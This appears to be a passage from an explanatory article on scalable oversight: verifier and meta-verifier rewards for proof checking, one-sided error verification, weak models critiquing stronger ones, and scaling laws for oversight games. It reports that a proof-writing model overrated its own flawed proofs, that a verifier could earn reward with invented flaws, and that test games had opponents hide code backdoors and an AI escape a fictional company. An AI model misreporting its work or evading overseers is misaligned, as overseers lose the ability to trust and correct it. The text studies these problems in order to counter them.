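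This reward did not depend on whether the reported flaws were real, so the researchers had mathematicians grade lists of flaws and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, which is also between 0 and 1, so a correct score supported only by invented flaws could receive zero reward.

Training the verifier to earn higher grades from the meta-verifier raised the average grade of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier also gave the grades in this comparison, so part of the rise may reflect its biases rather than better analyses.

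The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Without special training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward, once it follows the required format, became

0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own score × grade of its self-critique)

A model that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if its self-critique is accurate and nothing if the self-critique rates the proof as perfect. For a proof with minor errors, the reward is 0.62 with an accurate self-critique and at most 0.50 with one that rates the proof as perfect. The model therefore receives more reward for reporting its mistakes, and more still for fixing them before it finishes.

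Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to label new proofs without people. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes several times on each analysis that reports a flaw. If it confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets full marks. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. They write that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one and takes fewer examples to learn, but they give no measurements of either difference.

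Experts found that the automatic labels agreed well with their judgement. They also graded the finished model's competition proofs, which fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those grades came from outside the training loop, so they are good evidence that errors had not built up badly over the rounds. The grades don't give a value for c, and the researchers didn't add a third model to check the meta-verifier.

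Later work suggests that the second check is needed for stronger models too. *AdvancedMathBench* tested 11 models on 888 proofs with expert notes. The share of flawed proofs that models correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the model gave sound reasons. For GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. The model that checked the reasons agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, but it could read the experts' notes, which a second-level critic wouldn't have on a new problem. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to a model that checks images.

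### Finding a flaw and confirming it

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared judging solutions with judging criticisms of them. On research-level mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b distinguished valid from invalid solutions with an AUROC of 0.68. When it was given one proposed error and asked whether the error was real and serious, its AUROC was 0.90. The gap is large, although the two scores don't measure exactly the same difficulty, because some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss.

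Their system, OSVerify, uses this difference. One part searches the whole solution and then smaller and smaller pieces of it for possible errors. Another part checks each error separately, and the system rejects the solution if any of them is confirmed as serious. The researchers allowed it to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions and counted how many invalid ones it caught:

| Method | Putnam problems | Research-level problems |
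|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained error checker | 89.6% | 62.3% |

More votes on the whole solution didn't close the gap, because the benefit of voting levelled off. OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed.

Searching more widely for errors makes the system more likely to reject valid solutions. If it proposes 20 false errors in a valid solution and wrongly confirms each with a probability of 1%, it rejects the solution about 18% of the time. The second level therefore has to be more reliable when the first level reports more errors.

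### Can a weaker model criticise a stronger one?

Recursive reward modelling often relies on an assistant that is less capable than the model it helps to judge. Jin and colleagues had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model then revised its answers, and its accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions. In another pair, the critic could solve only 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it helped a stronger model improve from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

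The researchers didn't test revision without a critique, so some of these gains may come from the second attempt. They did test reusing a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, when such a critique was available. With 16 attempts at each instruction task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without critiques, 88.0% with the harmful critiques and 90.8% with the ordinary ones, so most of the improvement didn't depend on good advice. On the science questions, the corresponding figures were 83.8%, 83.3% and 90.4%, so the improvement there did depend on good advice.

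Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to answer as they would have after reading a useful critique. Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a smaller model improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

Keeping only critiques that led to a correct answer stopped many of the weak critic's mistakes from reaching the strong model, which should lower c. But this filter relied on known answers, which a weak supervisor wouldn't have for a task beyond its ability.

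### How many steps are best?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how oversight depends on the gap in ability between overseer and opponent. Models of different strengths played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a malfunction in a program and the overseer has to spot it. In Debate, the overseer is a judge whom two debaters try to persuade. The other games were Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, and Wargames, in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company.

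The researchers gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer wins half the time against an equally rated opponent, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers compared these ratings with a measure of general ability based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with general ability while their opponents stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the opponent more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor.

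Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even the Debate result is poor, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates fall further as the gap grows.

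More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both sides' ratings in a game, and that the total gap is 400 points. The chance of success is then:

| Overseer's advantage when both sides are equally able | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |

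Extra steps help only if the task favours the overseer. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a limited range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

The researchers tested only single steps, then multiplied the chances of success at each step to estimate the chance of success over several. This assumes that one failure ruins everything after it, which in the recurrence means that w is 1 and c is 1 − e. The chance of success would be higher if later levels could catch earlier mistakes. Researchers could measure this by deliberately corrupting the assistant at one level and counting how many more wrong judgements people make at the next.
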